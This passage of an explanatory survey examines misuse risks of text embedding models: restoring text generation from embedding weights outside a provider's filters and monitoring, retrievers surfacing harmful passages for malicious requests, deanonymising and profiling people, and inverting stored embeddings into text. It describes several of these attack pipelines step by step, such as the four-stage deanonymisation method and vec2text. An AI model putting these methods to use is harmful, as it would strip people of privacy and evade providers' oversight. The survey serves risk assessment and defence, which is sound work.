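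Those models were still generators and had not also gone through contrastive training. Thennal D K and colleagues measured only embedding quality. There seems to be no published test of whether a generator can write again after losing most of its layers and then being turned into an embedding model. Models that have lost more of their layers would probably write poorly, but this is a guess based on related experiments.

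### Embedding models that never stop writing

Some methods avoid the loss. Muennighoff and colleagues trained a third copy of Mistral 7B on both tasks at once, using an instruction to specify which one to perform. It scored 66.8 on a standard embedding benchmark, matching the embedding-only copy, and 55.5 on writing, about the same as the generation-only copy's 55.2. The main drawback was extra computation during training. *GEM* (2026) also combines the two kinds of training, so that the model keeps its ability to predict tokens while it learns to embed.

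*LLM2Vec-Gen* (2026) leaves the generator's weights unchanged. It adds a few special tokens to the end of the input and trains only the new parts, so that the output for these tokens summarises the response the generator would have given. Without the special tokens, the model is still the original generator. LoRA, a common method that Thennal D K and colleagues also used, trains small additional matrices and likewise leaves the original weights unchanged. If a developer publishes these matrices as a separate file and the embedding model has kept all its layers, a user can run the original generator by not loading the matrices, without having to restore anything.

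Embedding models like these do write, and they are in commercial use. Gong and colleagues report that their model, which writes text before it embeds, has been part of an e-commerce search system with hundreds of millions of users since January 2026. Shoppers presumably see only the products it finds, but a person with the model's weights could make it print the text.

### When restored writing would matter

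For most published embedding models, restoring the ability to write gives a malicious person nothing new. Jina AI's small model started as Qwen3-0.6B-Base, which anyone can download and which already writes better than the embedding model would after a day of computing. The ModernBERT chatbots offer no advantage either, since better small generators are free. In these cases the marginal risk, meaning the harm a model adds beyond what existing tools allow, is close to zero.

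An embedding model may pose more risk if the generator it was made from is not public. Suppose a company offers its best generator only through an API but publishes the weights of an embedding model made from it. Those weights might contain much of what the generator learned. Someone with no legitimate access to the generator could fine-tune them to write again on a private machine, where the company's filters and monitoring would not apply.

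The size of that part is unknown, because existing experiments restored short texts or used generators that were already public. The company could find out before release by trying the fine-tuning itself. It could also publish a version with most of the later layers removed, which would probably make the ability to write well much harder to recover but would reduce embedding quality somewhat.

Gemini Embedding 2 is built from a generative model that is not public, and its customers receive only vectors. Restoring its ability to generate text would become a concern only if Google published the weights or someone stole them.

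## Can a search encoder help someone find dangerous information?

Search is one of the ordinary uses of an embedding model, so nobody has to restore or retrain the model to search with it. In *Exploiting Instruction-Following Retrievers for Malicious Information Retrieval* (March 2025), BehnamGhader, Meade and Reddy tested how well six retrievers find harmful text for someone who asks for it.

### Six retrievers and 520 malicious requests

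The requests came from AdvBench, a collection of harmful instructions that researchers use to test whether chatbots refuse. They cover cybercrime, chemical and biological weapons and drugs, misinformation, harassment and other illegal activities. Real harmful documents are hard to collect, so BehnamGhader and colleagues used Mistral-7B-Instruct, a freely available generative model, to write a document for each request, and checked the results with a safety classifier. They split the 520 documents into 1,796 passages of at most 100 tokens and mixed these with passages from the English Wikipedia.

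Each retriever then ranked the collection for each request. Top-1 accuracy is the share of requests for which the first result came from the matching document, and top-5 accuracy is the share for which at least one of the first five did. For comparison, the retrievers also searched for answers to two sets of harmless questions, Natural Questions and TriviaQA, where any passage containing the answer counted as correct. All figures are percentages.

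| Retriever | Made from a generator? | Malicious requests, top-1 | Malicious requests, top-5 | Natural Questions, top-1 | TriviaQA, top-1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPR | No | 15.96 | 34.42 | 44.52 | 53.12 |
| Contriever | No | 50.19 | 71.92 | 40.58 | 53.09 |
| Promptriever | Yes | 49.23 | 78.08 | 50.22 | 66.83 |
| BGE-en-icl | Yes | 52.69 | 78.46 | 62.66 | 74.65 |
| NV-Embed | Yes | 59.04 | 78.46 | 59.61 | 72.29 |
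| LLM2Vec | Yes | 61.35 | 81.92 | 50.91 | 66.62 |

Five of the six retrievers ranked a matching passage first for about half or more of the malicious requests. The same five had a matching passage in their first 20 results for more than 85% of requests, so a user willing to look past the first result would find a match more often.

Top-1 accuracy probably understates how often the user gets something harmful. Promptriever's first result came from the harmful documents for 99.4% of requests, but it matched the request for only 49.2%. Many AdvBench requests overlap (24 concern bombs), so a passage counted as a wrong answer may still help the person who made the request.

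Results were weaker for chemical and biological weapons and drugs, where top-1 accuracy ranged from 18.75% to 50%. Judging from these percentages, this category had only 32 requests, so each request changes the score by about three points.

### Why harmful and harmless accuracy tend to rise together

Contrastive training moves a question's embedding closer to its answer's, whatever the subject, so a developer who improves a retriever on harmless questions should expect it to improve on harmful ones too.

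BehnamGhader and colleagues describe the correlation between retrievers' accuracy on malicious requests and on harmless questions as strong. In the top-5 results, all four retrievers made from generators beat the two older ones on malicious requests and on both sets of harmless questions. The top-1 results are less consistent. Across the six retrievers, the correlation is about 0.5 for Natural Questions and 0.7 for TriviaQA, where 1 would be a perfect correlation. Without DPR, both figures fall below 0.4. Contriever slightly beats Promptriever on malicious requests, although it is far behind on harmless questions.

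A low score on malicious requests is therefore poor evidence of safety. DPR looks like the safest retriever in the table, but nobody designed it to avoid harmful text. It may handle AdvBench requests badly because its developers trained it on factual questions, while most of those requests are commands.

### A ranking has no room for "no"

*Dense Text Retrieval based on Pretrained Language Models* (2022), a survey of the field, defines retrieval as returning a ranked list of the *n* most relevant texts. A search system can compute a cosine similarity between any query and every stored passage, so it can always produce a ranking. Someone who searches a collection of tax guidance for a soup recipe still gets a first result, even though it isn't useful. A generative model can refuse in the text it outputs, but a retriever can return nothing only if someone adds a way for it to do so.

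*Towards Trustworthy Reranking* (Gisserot-Boukhlef, Faysse and colleagues, 2024) presents an addition of this kind. It calculates a confidence score from the relevance scores, for example the gap between the two highest, and withholds the ranking if confidence is below a threshold. If the threshold were a gap of 0.1, a vague but harmless query whose top scores are 0.48 and 0.47 would get no results, while a request for instructions to commit a crime, with top scores of 0.92 and 0.55, would get them. The mechanism measures whether the ranking is likely to be good, and a good ranking helps a malicious user find what they are looking for.

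Systems that combine a retriever with a generator can refuse requests, but the refusal comes from the generator. In the search agents that Zhan, Budiman-Chan and colleagues studied in *SafeSearch* (2025), the generator controls whether a search runs, whereas a simpler retrieval-augmented system runs one for every request.

BehnamGhader and colleagues conclude that safety training carried over poorly from generators to the embedding models made from them. LLM2Vec and Promptriever both started as versions of Llama 3.1 8B that Meta had trained to refuse harmful requests, but LLM2Vec found more of the harmful passages than any other retriever. The average top-1 accuracy of these two models was 55.3%, against 55.9% for NV-Embed and BGE-en-icl, whose underlying generators had no such training. The comparison is small, with two models on each side, and the models differ in other ways, but it shows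 no sign of a benefit from the training.

Safety training teaches a generative model what to write in response to a harmful request. Converting it to an embedding model removes the text generation but keeps the representation of the request, which has to be accurate whether the model refuses or answers. This is probably why safety training has so little effect on the resulting embedding model.

### Embedding the answer instead of the question

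*LLM2Vec-Gen*, from March 2026, tries to keep the caution by embedding the answer that the generator would have given. Training works as follows:

1. The generator writes its own answers to 160,000 questions from users.
2. A separate embedding model, made from the same generator, turns each answer into a vector *e*.
3. Software adds ten special tokens to the end of each question and runs the generator on it. A small added network converts the outputs for those ten tokens into a second vector, *ê*.
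4. Training adjusts the added parts to bring the two vectors together.

The quantity to minimise in the last step is the squared distance between them:

$$L_{\text{align}} = \|e - \hat{e}\|^2$$

A second training goal is for the generator to rebuild its answer from the outputs for the special tokens, which makes it possible to turn the embedding back into readable text. After training, a single pass over the question estimates the answer's embedding without the generator having to write an answer.

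For a harmless question, this moves the query's vector towards passages that resemble an answer. For a harmful request, the generator's likely answer is a refusal, so the vector moves towards text about refusals and the law, and away from instructions. The test used the same 520 requests, and the baseline was the embedding model from step 2. The scores are top-5 accuracies in per cent, so lower is safer.

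| Size of the Qwen3 generator (weights) | Ordinary embedding | Embedding of the likely answer | Relative fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 31.5 | 25.2 | 20.1% |
| 1.7 billion | 46.7 | 36.2 | 22.6% |
| 4 billion | 50.8 | 42.5 | 16.3% |
| 8 billion | 54.2 | 45.0 | 17.0% |

The fall isn't a side effect of worse retrieval, since scores on ordinary retrieval tasks rose from 34.9 to 38.3 for the 1.7-billion-parameter model and from 42.7 to 43.3 for the 8-billion-parameter model, and dropped only slightly for the 4-billion-parameter model. The method is therefore a better way to reach a low score than using DPR, which scored low because it was bad at retrieval.

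The improvement is still modest. The 8-billion-parameter model with the safer embeddings finds a matching harmful passage more often than the 0.6-billion-parameter model without them. One likely reason is that refusals mention the topic of the request. A refusal to explain fraud is still about fraud, so its embedding may remain fairly close to that of a guide to committing it. In a sample of 100 malicious requests, the refusals were less similar to one another (average cosine 0.377) than the requests were (0.519).

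The method's results also depend on which model writes the training answers. When the smallest Qwen3 model wrote them, the resulting embedding model generally retrieved more harmful passages than the ordinary baseline.

Retraining can have larger effects on models that embed images and text together. *ShieldCLIP* (2026) adapts one such model, CLIP, so that unsafe queries retrieve harmless items. When the queries were unsafe images, the first result was harmful at most 0.4% of the time for three sources of real images, but 20.8% and 22.6% of the time on two other test sets.

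None of this stops people who can choose their own model. The version of LLM2Vec in the 2025 study is free to download and has a top-5 accuracy of 81.9% on the malicious requests. Safer embeddings are more useful to a company that wants its search service to return less harmful material. The company can also filter queries, results or the collection, as Indira Saravanan and Fraser suggest for retrieval-augmented systems in *RAG-Safety-Bench* (2026).

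### What the artificial collection leaves out

The harmful passages in the 2025 study were unusually easy to retrieve because a language model had written each one in response to a specific request. Each passage therefore shared the request's subject and often much of its wording. Few real documents match a user's query this closely.

BehnamGhader and colleagues also warn that retrievers may favour machine-written text. Huang, Bi and colleagues (2026), in *Relevance Supervision Can Teach Neural Retrievers to Prefer LLM-Generated Text*, confirmed this for one type of retriever. They tested 13 models on collections in which each human passage had a machine-written counterpart with the same meaning. Models trained mainly on search queries with labelled relevant passages ranked the machine-written version higher in nearly every collection. General-purpose embedding models showed no consistent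 preference.

This bias could inflate the share of requests for which some harmful passage ranked first, since the harmful passages were machine-written, unlike the Wikipedia ones. It matters less for the main accuracy figures, because there a retriever had to pick the matching document out of 520 written by the same generator, and a general bias toward that generator's style wouldn't help.

Newer retrievers also accept instructions, so users can describe the passage they want in detail. BehnamGhader and colleagues tested this on Promptriever with 50 of the requests and ten passages for each. Given a detailed description of one passage, Promptriever ranked it 2.09 on average, where 0 is the top. But a generative model had written each description from the passage, so the test represents a user who already knows a good deal about the document they want.

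The largest limit is the collection. A retriever can surface only what somebody has already written and stored, and in this study the researchers put the harmful documents there. The documents came from a generator that anyone can download, so a person who wanted them could have asked the generator and skipped the search. (A real document might be more useful than these, because the safety classifier judged whether the text was harmful, not whether the instructions would work.)

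Two studies of Wikipedia suggest how much harmful information an ordinary collection holds. An, Zhang and Dredze (2025), in *RAG LLMs are Not Safer*, ran 5,592 harmful questions through a keyword search of 20.5 million Wikipedia paragraphs. Only 5.3% of the five-paragraph result sets contained a harmful answer. Indira Saravanan and Fraser started with relevant Wikipedia articles and had a generator write harmful questions that the articles already answer. They ended up with 987 questions, including 304 about explosives but only eight about biological weapons.

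The two results are compatible. Wikipedia contains some dangerous information, but it seldom contains the answer to a harmful question chosen without regard to its contents. The 5.3% figure could be too low, because keyword search may have missed paragraphs that an embedding model would have found. All three research teams also found that retrieved passages can make a generator's answers more harmful. When that happens, it is harder to say which part of the system is responsible.

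### What embeddings add to keyword search and web search

BM25, the standard keyword method, scores a passage by the query words it contains, giving rare words more weight. An embedding model should do better when the searcher and the document use different words, for instance when the searcher doesn't know the technical term. That advantage would be its marginal risk in this setting, but no published study seems to have measured it by running both methods on the same malicious requests. BehnamGhader and colleagues released their data, so the comparison wouldn't take much work.

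Comparisons on harmless material suggest that embedding models can find information better than keyword search, but not reliably. *Towards Semi-Automatically Comparing Keyword-Based and Semantic Search Accuracy* (2026) compared a company's existing keyword search with an embedding-based retriever and found a moderate advantage for the retriever. *Diagnosing Evidence Utilization in Long-Context and Retrieval-Augmented Language Models* (2026) tested questions that need several passages to answer. With three results per question, keyword search found all the needed passages for 54.0% of questions in one dataset, compared with 40.5% for the embedding model. In another dataset, the embedding model did better, with 47.2% compared with 36.8% for keyword search.

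For material on the open web, a search encoder should be compared with ordinary search engines, which already return plenty of harmful content. Ofcom's *Search engines can act as one-click gateways to self-harm and suicide content* (2024) presents research for the UK's communications regulator on five search engines, including Google and Bing. The researchers entered common search terms linked to self-injury, along with coded phrases that online communities use. According to STV News' *Search engines can be one click gateways to harmful content Ofcom warns*, 22% of the more than 37,000 links they analysed led to content that glorified or gave instructions for self-harm, suicide or eating disorders. The share would be far lower for searches in general, since the researchers chose terms likely to produce such results.

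A downloaded embedding model adds little to a search for public information, because its user has no index of the web to match a search engine's. It could add more for text that no search engine covers, such as a stolen archive of emails or a copy of a closed forum. Someone who has that text could also search it privately by keyword, but an embedding model can find passages whose wording they couldn't guess, whether they are looking for a set of instructions or a particular person.

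## Can embeddings identify or profile people?

People who write under a pseudonym can give themselves away by what they mention, such as a job or a home town, and by how they write. Embedding models can compare texts on either basis. They can therefore help with deanonymisation, which means linking a pseudonymous account or text to a real person or to that person's other accounts. They can also help with attribute inference, the prediction of a personal characteristic such as age or religion, which Cohere lists among the malicious uses of its embeddings. Both are possible for anyone who can read the target's posts. (Someone who has only leaked vectors faces a different task, which the next section covers.)

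### Matching LinkedIn profiles to Hacker News accounts

Lermen, Swanson and colleagues report the most detailed test of deanonymisation in *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (February 2026). They collected 987 LinkedIn profiles whose owners had linked to them from their biographies on Hacker News, a discussion site popular with programmers. These links showed which accounts belonged to the same person. A language model then removed names, links and other direct identifiers from the Hacker News accounts, and the task was to find each person's account among about 89,000.

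The method has four stages:

1. **Extract.** A generative model reads each user's posts and writes a short biographical profile. It also summarises the LinkedIn pages.
2. **Search.** An embedding model embeds all the profiles, and software finds the 100 Hacker News profiles closest to each LinkedIn profile.
3. **Reason.** A generative model picks the likeliest match from those 100, or none, and a more capable one checks the choice.
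4. **Calibrate.** The checking model gives a confidence score, and the attacker keeps only the guesses that score above some threshold.

Lermen and colleagues report recall at a given precision. Suppose a blackmailer has 100 LinkedIn profiles. He names a Hacker News account for 30 of them and is right 27 times. His precision is 27/30, or 90%, and his recall is 27/100, or 27%. If he guesses only when he is more confident, his precision should rise and his recall will fall.

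| Matching method | Recall at 90% precision | Recall at 99% precision |
|---|---|---|
| Classical matching | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Embedding search | 26.3% | 4.4% |
| Embedding search and generative reasoning | 54.2% | 45.1% |

The classical method adapts a 2008 attack that matched anonymous Netflix ratings to public film reviews. It checks each person against a list of 332 attributes, such as programming languages, cities and employers, and looks for the largest overlap, giving rare attributes more weight. At 90% precision, this method found one person, while embedding search found about 260, with about 29 wrong guesses. Adding the reasoning stage raised the number found to about 535.

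At 99% precision, embedding search found only about 43 people, while the full method found about 445. The smaller number is sensitive to individual errors, since one wrong guess alongside 43 right ones would bring precision below 98%, but the gap between the two methods is far too large for this to explain.

Embedding search does badly here because it produces little beyond a ranking. Its only measure of confidence in this test was the gap between the two highest similarity scores. If two software developers in Leeds had both worked for banks, their profiles would get nearly the same embedding, and the gap would be tiny. A generative model given both profiles can detect that one man graduated in 2009 and the other remembers using punched cards.

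A second experiment supports the same conclusion. Lermen and colleagues split the comment histories of 5,000 Reddit users into an earlier and a later half, a year apart, and tried to match the halves. For about 80% of users, the right half was among the 15 closest of 10,000 candidates. But a high similarity score did not reliably indicate that a particular match was correct.

### How much of the result belongs to the embedding model

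In the main test, the embedding model received a generator's summaries of people's biographical details instead of their posts, so the 26.3% score reflects both models combined. A generator also filled in the classical method's checklists for the Hacker News users. The comparison therefore shows which matching method works best after a generator has processed the posts.

Lermen and colleagues don't report a test on the original posts. An embedding model would probably do worse on those, by an unknown amount, because hundreds of comments on databases and politics could obscure someone's few remarks about their employer.

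The embedding model mainly saves work. Comparing every LinkedIn profile with every Hacker News account would mean checking about 88 million pairs. With a shortlist of 100 candidates for each person, the generator considers fewer than 100,000 pairs, about 0.1% of the total.

An attacker with a single target may not need to set up an embedding search. Lermen and colleagues also tested an agent, a generative model that can search the web by itself. They gave it descriptions of 338 Hacker News users with the direct identifiers removed, and it named 226 of them correctly and 25 wrongly, at a cost of $1 to $4 per person. The search engines it used may have relied on embeddings, and the researchers couldn't separate the embeddings' contribution from the agent's.

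The generative model's advantage over embedding search grows with the number of candidate accounts. As the number of Hacker News accounts rose from 1,000 to 89,000, recall at 90% precision fell from 48% to 27% for embedding search, but only from 68% to 55% with a generative model's reasoning. Extending those trends to a million accounts gives roughly 12% for embedding search and 45% with reasoning.

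### When most people have no account to find

All these figures come from people who were probably easier to identify than most. Someone who links to LinkedIn from a forum biography isn't trying hard to stay anonymous, and may reveal more in other posts.

Every LinkedIn profile in the main test also had a matching account, whereas most people have never posted on Hacker News. Let π be the share of people who do have an account in the pool. The attacker finds the right account for a share *R* of them and names a wrong one for a share *W*. For a share *F* of the people with no account, he names one anyway. Then

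$$\text{precision} = \frac{\pi R}{\pi R + \pi W + (1-\pi)F}$$

When *R* = 27%, *W* = 3% and *F* = 3%, an attacker trying to identify 1,000 people who all have accounts makes 270 right guesses and 30 wrong ones, for a precision of 90%. If only 100 of the 1,000 have accounts, he makes 27 right guesses and 3 wrong ones about those people, plus 27 wrong ones about the other 900, and his precision drops to 47%.

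An attacker can regain precision by guessing less often. From the Reddit data, Lermen and colleagues calculate that an attacker could still reach about 9% recall at 90% precision if only one person in 10,000 had a match. This estimate is shaky because it requires *F*, the share of unmatched people who are wrongly matched, to be about one in a million, and they had only about 5,000 unmatched people on whom to measure it. Even with no wrong guesses among those 5,000, the true rate could easily be one in 10,000, and precision would then be about 8%. The method clearly works when a match is likely, but its reliability is uncertain when matches are very rare.

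### Why providers may struggle to block it

Companies that offer models through an API could try to detect deanonymisation and refuse to help with it. Lermen and colleagues are pessimistic about this because their method consists of summarising, searching and ranking, each of which looks like ordinary use. In the Reddit test, the generator did refuse to summarise 83 users, but because of the content of their comments, not the purpose of the summary.

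The embedding step is probably the hardest to police, since a request for embeddings reveals little about its purpose. Lermen and colleagues suggest that websites could make the attack harder by limiting bulk downloads and detecting automated copying of users' posts.

### Linking texts by writing style

Some embedding models work directly on a person's writing, with no generative model to summarise it first. Developers use contrastive training to teach these models to place texts by the same author close together.

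A strong recent example is SADIRI-v2, which Agarwal, Barry and colleagues (2025) describe in *Cross-Genre Authorship Attribution via LLM-Based Retrieve-and-Rerank*. They trained it on texts by 197,559 authors, choosing the two texts by each author that differed most in subject so that the model couldn't succeed by matching topics.

The test was similarly strict. In one case, the search started from instructions for making a curtain tie-back and had to find the same author's news article about earthquakes in Turkey and Syria. The collection contained texts by tens of thousands of authors. The scores below are the percentage of searches that returned a text by the right author among the first eight results.

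| Model | Weights | Longer texts (median 581 words) | Shorter texts (median 206 words) |
|---|---|---|---|
| General-purpose embedding model | 0.1 billion | 0.2 | 0.7 |
| LUAR, an earlier style model | 0.1 billion | 7.2 | 18.2 |
| SADIRI, the previous version | 0.3 billion | 26.0 | 34.0 |
| SADIRI-v2, smallest | 0.6 billion | 27.5 | 30.6 |
| SADIRI-v2, largest | 12 billion | 42.1 | 59.9 |
| SADIRI-v2, largest, with a reranker | 12 billion each | 48.3 | 68.4 |

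The general-purpose model fails because it matches texts by subject, and in this test the texts on the same subject are nearly always by different authors. A stalker who wants to link accounts by style therefore needs an embedding model trained for that purpose, and training one takes a large collection of texts by known authors.

None of these systems generates text. The reranker takes two texts together and outputs a score for how likely they are to share an author. SADIRI-v2 is built on generative models, and the larger ones give better results. But the previous version, built on the masked model RoBERTa, performed about as well as the smallest SADIRI-v2, so an embedding model doesn't have to come from a generative model to link texts by style.

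Placing a correct answer among the first eight results is much weaker than identifying someone, because the system didn't have to decide which of the eight was right, and every search had at least one correct answer in the collection. More text per person should help. *Aggregation-Aware Synthetic Text Generation Against Authorship Re-Identification* (2026) cites a Reddit experiment by Bao and Carpuat in which the chance of finding the author in the first eight results rose from 2% with one comment to 93% with 16.

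Generators can also compare writing styles, but the evidence on how well they do it is mixed. Habib, Adewumi and colleagues (2026), in *Author Representation Strategies for Zero-Shot Authorship Attribution*, tested methods on blog posts, with one writing sample per candidate author. A method based on style embeddings beat three openly available generators that received the samples, or descriptions of them, in a prompt. But the generators were fairly small and from 2024 or earlier. Habib and colleagues also cite an earlier experiment on blogs and emails in which GPT-4 scored 84% with writing samples in the prompt, while an open Mistral model scored 11%. Their own result is therefore probably weak evidence about the best current generators.

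Embeddings have a clearer advantage when there are very many texts to compare. A generative model's prompt can hold writing samples from ten bloggers, but samples from tens of thousands would need many prompts for every new text.

### Inferring personal characteristics

To predict someone's age or religion from an embedding, an attacker needs a small classifier trained on embeddings of texts by people whose age or religion is already known. The classifier can then make predictions about new people with very little computation.

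In *Debiasing Without Protected Attributes*, Shao, Zhao and colleagues (2026) measured how much such a classifier can learn. They wanted to remove personal information from models' internal representations, so they first had to check that it was there. They ran users' self-descriptions from four Stack Exchange communities through BERT without changing its weights, then trained simple classifiers on the output. No user appeared in both the training and the test data.

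The classifiers got a user's gender right 62% to 75% of the time, depending on the community, compared with about 50% for guessing. They picked the right country out of five 48% to 58% of the time. Guessing would score above 20% on countries, because some were more common than others. Llama 3.1 8B, a generative model that Shao and colleagues used in the same way, did about as well on gender and better on country, which it got right 56% to 67% of the time. The gender labels came from users' display names, so some were presumably wrong.

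Agarwalla and Sayer (2026) also predicted gender, age and country better than chance in *Hidden Signals in Language*, using a small embedding model and more than a million Reddit comments. They first searched for combinations of forum and characteristic that looked promising, so their average results are probably too favourable.

*Personality Inference From Semistructured Interviews Using Large Language Models* (Zhu, Maharjan and colleagues, 2026) compares embeddings directly with generators. The researchers tried several ways of predicting 518 people's scores on a personality questionnaire from transcripts of interviews with them. They measured accuracy as the correlation between predicted and actual scores, where 1 is a perfect prediction and 0 is no better than chance.

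| Trait | GPT-5 mini with a simple prompt | OpenAI embeddings with a trained regression | GPT-4.1 mini after fine-tuning (better of two runs) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conscientiousness | 0.16 | 0.57 | 0.72 |
| Agreeableness | 0.07 | 0.53 | 0.63 |
| Neuroticism | −0.03 | 0.25 | 0.42 |
| Extraversion | −0.09 | 0.25 | 0.39 |
| Openness | −0.03 | 0.06 | −0.09 |

The generator was almost useless with a simple prompt. The embeddings did much better, and a generator trained on the same kind of labelled examples did even better on four of the five traits. So labelled examples seem to matter more here than the choice between an embedding model and a generator.

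The results may overstate how well the two trained methods work. The sample combined firefighters, people with multiple sclerosis, injured adults, students and others, and the interview questions differed between groups. A model that identified a firefighter from his answers could predict the average score for firefighters and do fairly well without detecting anything else about him. The test also used only about 100 people.

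*Psychometric Evaluation of Large Language Model Embeddings for Personality Trait Prediction* (Maharjan, Jin and colleagues, 2025) found a similar advantage, averaging 45%, over a prompted generator on Reddit posts. But the study treated each post as a separate case, and the posts came from only 1,568 users. Posts by the same person were probably in both the training and test data, so the model may have learned to recognise people instead of traits.

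Generators do far better on characteristics that leave factual clues. *GraphProfiler* (Khan, He and colleagues, 2026) tested three profiling methods that use GPT-4o and need no labelled examples. On invented user histories, the methods got 86.7% to 88.7% of answers right across eight characteristics, including income, occupation and place of birth. On real comment histories from 208 Reddit users, the two stronger methods scored 84.6% and 92.1% for age and sex together. The scoring was lenient, since an age range counted as correct if it included the person's age.

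These figures aren't comparable with the results from BERT, because a long comment history reveals more than a short self-description. In practice, the user of a classifier has to prepare labelled examples for each new characteristic, because a classifier trained to predict gender can't predict where someone works. A generator can answer a new question without such examples and identify the posts that support its answer. With GraphProfiler, those posts were typically about 3% of a Reddit user's comments.

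### What an embedding model can do without a generator

An embedding model can link texts by style without a generative model, and with a small trained classifier it can sort people by a characteristic chosen in advance. Either use could do serious harm. For example, someone listing the probable members of a religious minority on a forum could accept many errors and would not need a written explanation from a model.

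Embeddings mostly reduce the effort of finding a person's account by its content. The best results also require a generative model to write the profiles and choose between similar candidates. In practice, open-ended profiling without labelled examples also requires a generative model, unless a human reads the text.

Someone looking for a single target can often check the search results by hand instead of using a generative model. The largest SADIRI-v2 embedding model put a text by the right author among its first 100 results in about 85% of searches, even without the reranker. A stalker could read 100 posts in an evening and look for details he recognises. Someone who wants to unmask thousands of people can't check all the results by hand, so he depends much more on a generative model.

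These results mostly support the premise that generators can do whatever embedding models can, at least when there are few people to compare. With tens of thousands of people, an attacker who has only a generator would do better to convert it into an embedding model first.

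## Do stored embeddings expose the text they were made from?

Suppose a clinic wants to make its patients' messages searchable and rents space in another company's vector database, a system for storing and comparing embeddings. The clinic keeps the messages on its own computers and sends the company only their embeddings. These look like random numbers to the clinic's staff, so they guard them less carefully than the messages. The Gradient's *Do text embeddings perfectly encode text?* raises the possibility that someone hacks into the database or that the company sells the data to advertisers. The harm in either case would depend on whether anyone can turn the embeddings back into text, a process researchers call embedding inversion.

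An embedding vector has plenty of room to encode a short text. Specifying 32 tokens from a vocabulary of about 32,000 takes roughly 480 bits, while a vector of 768 32-bit numbers has 24,576. Zhu, Shao and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Privacy Risks of Embeddings Induced by Large Language Models*, describe a widespread belief that embeddings are private. The belief is understandable, since an embedding model has no way to run backwards.

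### Guess, embed, correct

The best-known inversion method is vec2text, which Morris, Kuleshov and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Text Embeddings Reveal (Almost) As Much As Text*. The attacker needs to know which embedding model produced the vectors and to be able to run it, for example through its API. The method looks for the text whose embedding is closest to the stolen one:

$$\hat{x} = \arg\max_x \cos(\phi(x), e)$$

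Here *e* is the stolen vector, φ is the embedding model and *x̂* is the best-matching text. Nobody could try every possible text, so vec2text narrows the search:

1. A generative model, trained on millions of texts and their embeddings, writes a first guess from the stolen vector.
2. The attacker runs the embedding model on the guess.
3. A second generative model receives both vectors, the difference between them and the guess itself, and writes a corrected text.
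4. The attacker embeds the corrected text and repeats the third step.

In one example, the original text was a sentence about the German artist Nabo Gass. The first guess already had his name.

| Round | Date of birth | Birthplace | Occupation | Cosine with the stolen vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11 August 1974 | Erlangen | Artist | 0.85 |
| 2 | 18 August 1954 | Egeland | Painter and glass artist | 0.99 |
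| 3 | 25 August 1954 | Ebingen | Painter and glass artist | 0.99 |
| 4 | 25 August, 1954 | Ebingen | Painter and glass artist | 1.00 |

The third guess matched the original text except for a missing comma. The attacker can also use the cosine similarity to decide when to stop, because two different texts rarely have the same embedding. A score of 0.99 is less reliable evidence of a match, since the second guess scored that high with the wrong birthday and town.

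Vec2text recovered 92% of texts exactly under favourable conditions. The texts were 32-token passages from Wikipedia, like those in the training data, and the embeddings came from GTR, a freely available model from 2021. The attack made 50 rounds of corrections and kept several candidate texts at each round. With only one candidate, it recovered 40.6%. Zhang and colleagues attribute the 92% figure to an earlier method, GEIA, but GEIA recovered none of the texts exactly in the comparison by Morris and colleagues.

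Seputis, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Privacy of Text Embeddings*, repeated the test with the published weights and got 94.0%.

Longer texts are much harder to recover exactly. Morris and colleagues recovered 60.9% of 32-token texts exactly from an OpenAI model's embeddings, but only 8.0% of texts that averaged 81 tokens. Search systems often embed passages of several hundred tokens, and the researchers didn't test any that long.

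A partial reconstruction can still do harm. Morris and colleagues also tried vec2text on the first 32 tokens of hospital notes, with invented names in place of the real ones. They recovered only 26% of the notes exactly, but 89% of the full names. Seputis and colleagues tested passwords from a real leak and recovered 36% of the easy ones and 4% of the hard ones from an OpenAI model's embeddings. But they embedded each password by itself, and a password in the middle of an email would probably be harder to recover.

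### Commercial models in 2026

In *How Much Do Modern Embeddings Reveal?*, Elaasar and Lopes (2026) applied vec2text to GTR and to two newer, commercial models, OpenAI's text-embedding-3-small and Mistral's mistral-embed. They used 800 texts in each of five categories, each 60 to 80 characters (about a dozen words) long. The table shows the percentage of texts that vec2text recovered exactly, ignoring capitalization and surrounding spaces.

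| Type of text | OpenAI | Mistral | GTR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Health-related instructions | 47.4 | 31.6 | 14.8 |
| General instructions | 24.5 | 18.5 | 11.1 |
| Paraphrased general instructions | 19.8 | 12.6 | 8.1 |
| Wikipedia passages | 14.4 | 9.9 | 9.0 |
| Short pieces of computer code | 9.8 | 7.0 | 6.0 |

These rates are far below 92%, but the attack was much weaker, with at most five rounds of corrections and one candidate at a time. An attacker who used more rounds and more candidates would probably recover more. Training the two generative models for OpenAI's embeddings took about 62 hours on five graphics processors. Once trained, they work on anyone's vectors from the same embedding model.

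The health-related texts were requests that people might type into a chatbot, not medical records. Many of these requests have a standard form, such as "What are the symptoms of...", which may explain part of the high score. If a vector encoded only that someone was asking about the symptoms of diabetes, a generative model could still produce an exact match by using the usual wording. The lower scores for paraphrased instructions are consistent with this explanation, although Elaasar and Lopes caution that the comparison doesn't isolate the cause.

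They also had no baseline to show how much text the generative model can guess from common phrasing alone. They could have given it the embedding of an unrelated text and counted the exact matches, though there would presumably be very few, because the model would have to guess the subject as well as the wording. The exact-match rates may exaggerate how much of the wording a vector preserves, because the model may have guessed some of it. But a correct guess that the text mentions diabetes still reveals the disease.

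All the texts were in English. Each result comes from a single training run, and a second run could change the scores, so the ranking of the three embedding models is tentative. The study also didn't count how many names and numbers the inexact reconstructions preserved, which would matter most to a patient.

### Vectors from an unknown model

Some recent methods need less preparation than vec2text. *Universal Zero-shot Embedding Inversion* (2025) presents a correction model that works across embedding models without retraining. *Embedding Inference Attack* (2026) describes Zero2Text, in which an ordinary generative model proposes sentences and the attacker's software scores them against the stolen vector. But every reconstruction method in that paper's overview needs either access to the embedding model or leaked texts paired with their vectors, and an attacker who finds a file of vectors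 may not know which model made them.

*Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings* (Jha, Zhang et al., 2025) presents a way around this requirement. Its method, vec2vec, translates vectors from an unknown model into the space of a known one. It relies on different embedding models arranging texts in similar patterns. For example, a message about an invoice lies near one about a payment in both spaces, even though the two models represent each message with different numbers.

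The attacker first embeds a large collection of his own texts with a model he has. He then trains a network to translate between the two sets of vectors so that:

- a second network, trained to spot fakes, can't tell translated vectors from real ones;
- a vector translated into the other space and back ends up near where it started;
- any two vectors are about as similar after translation as before.

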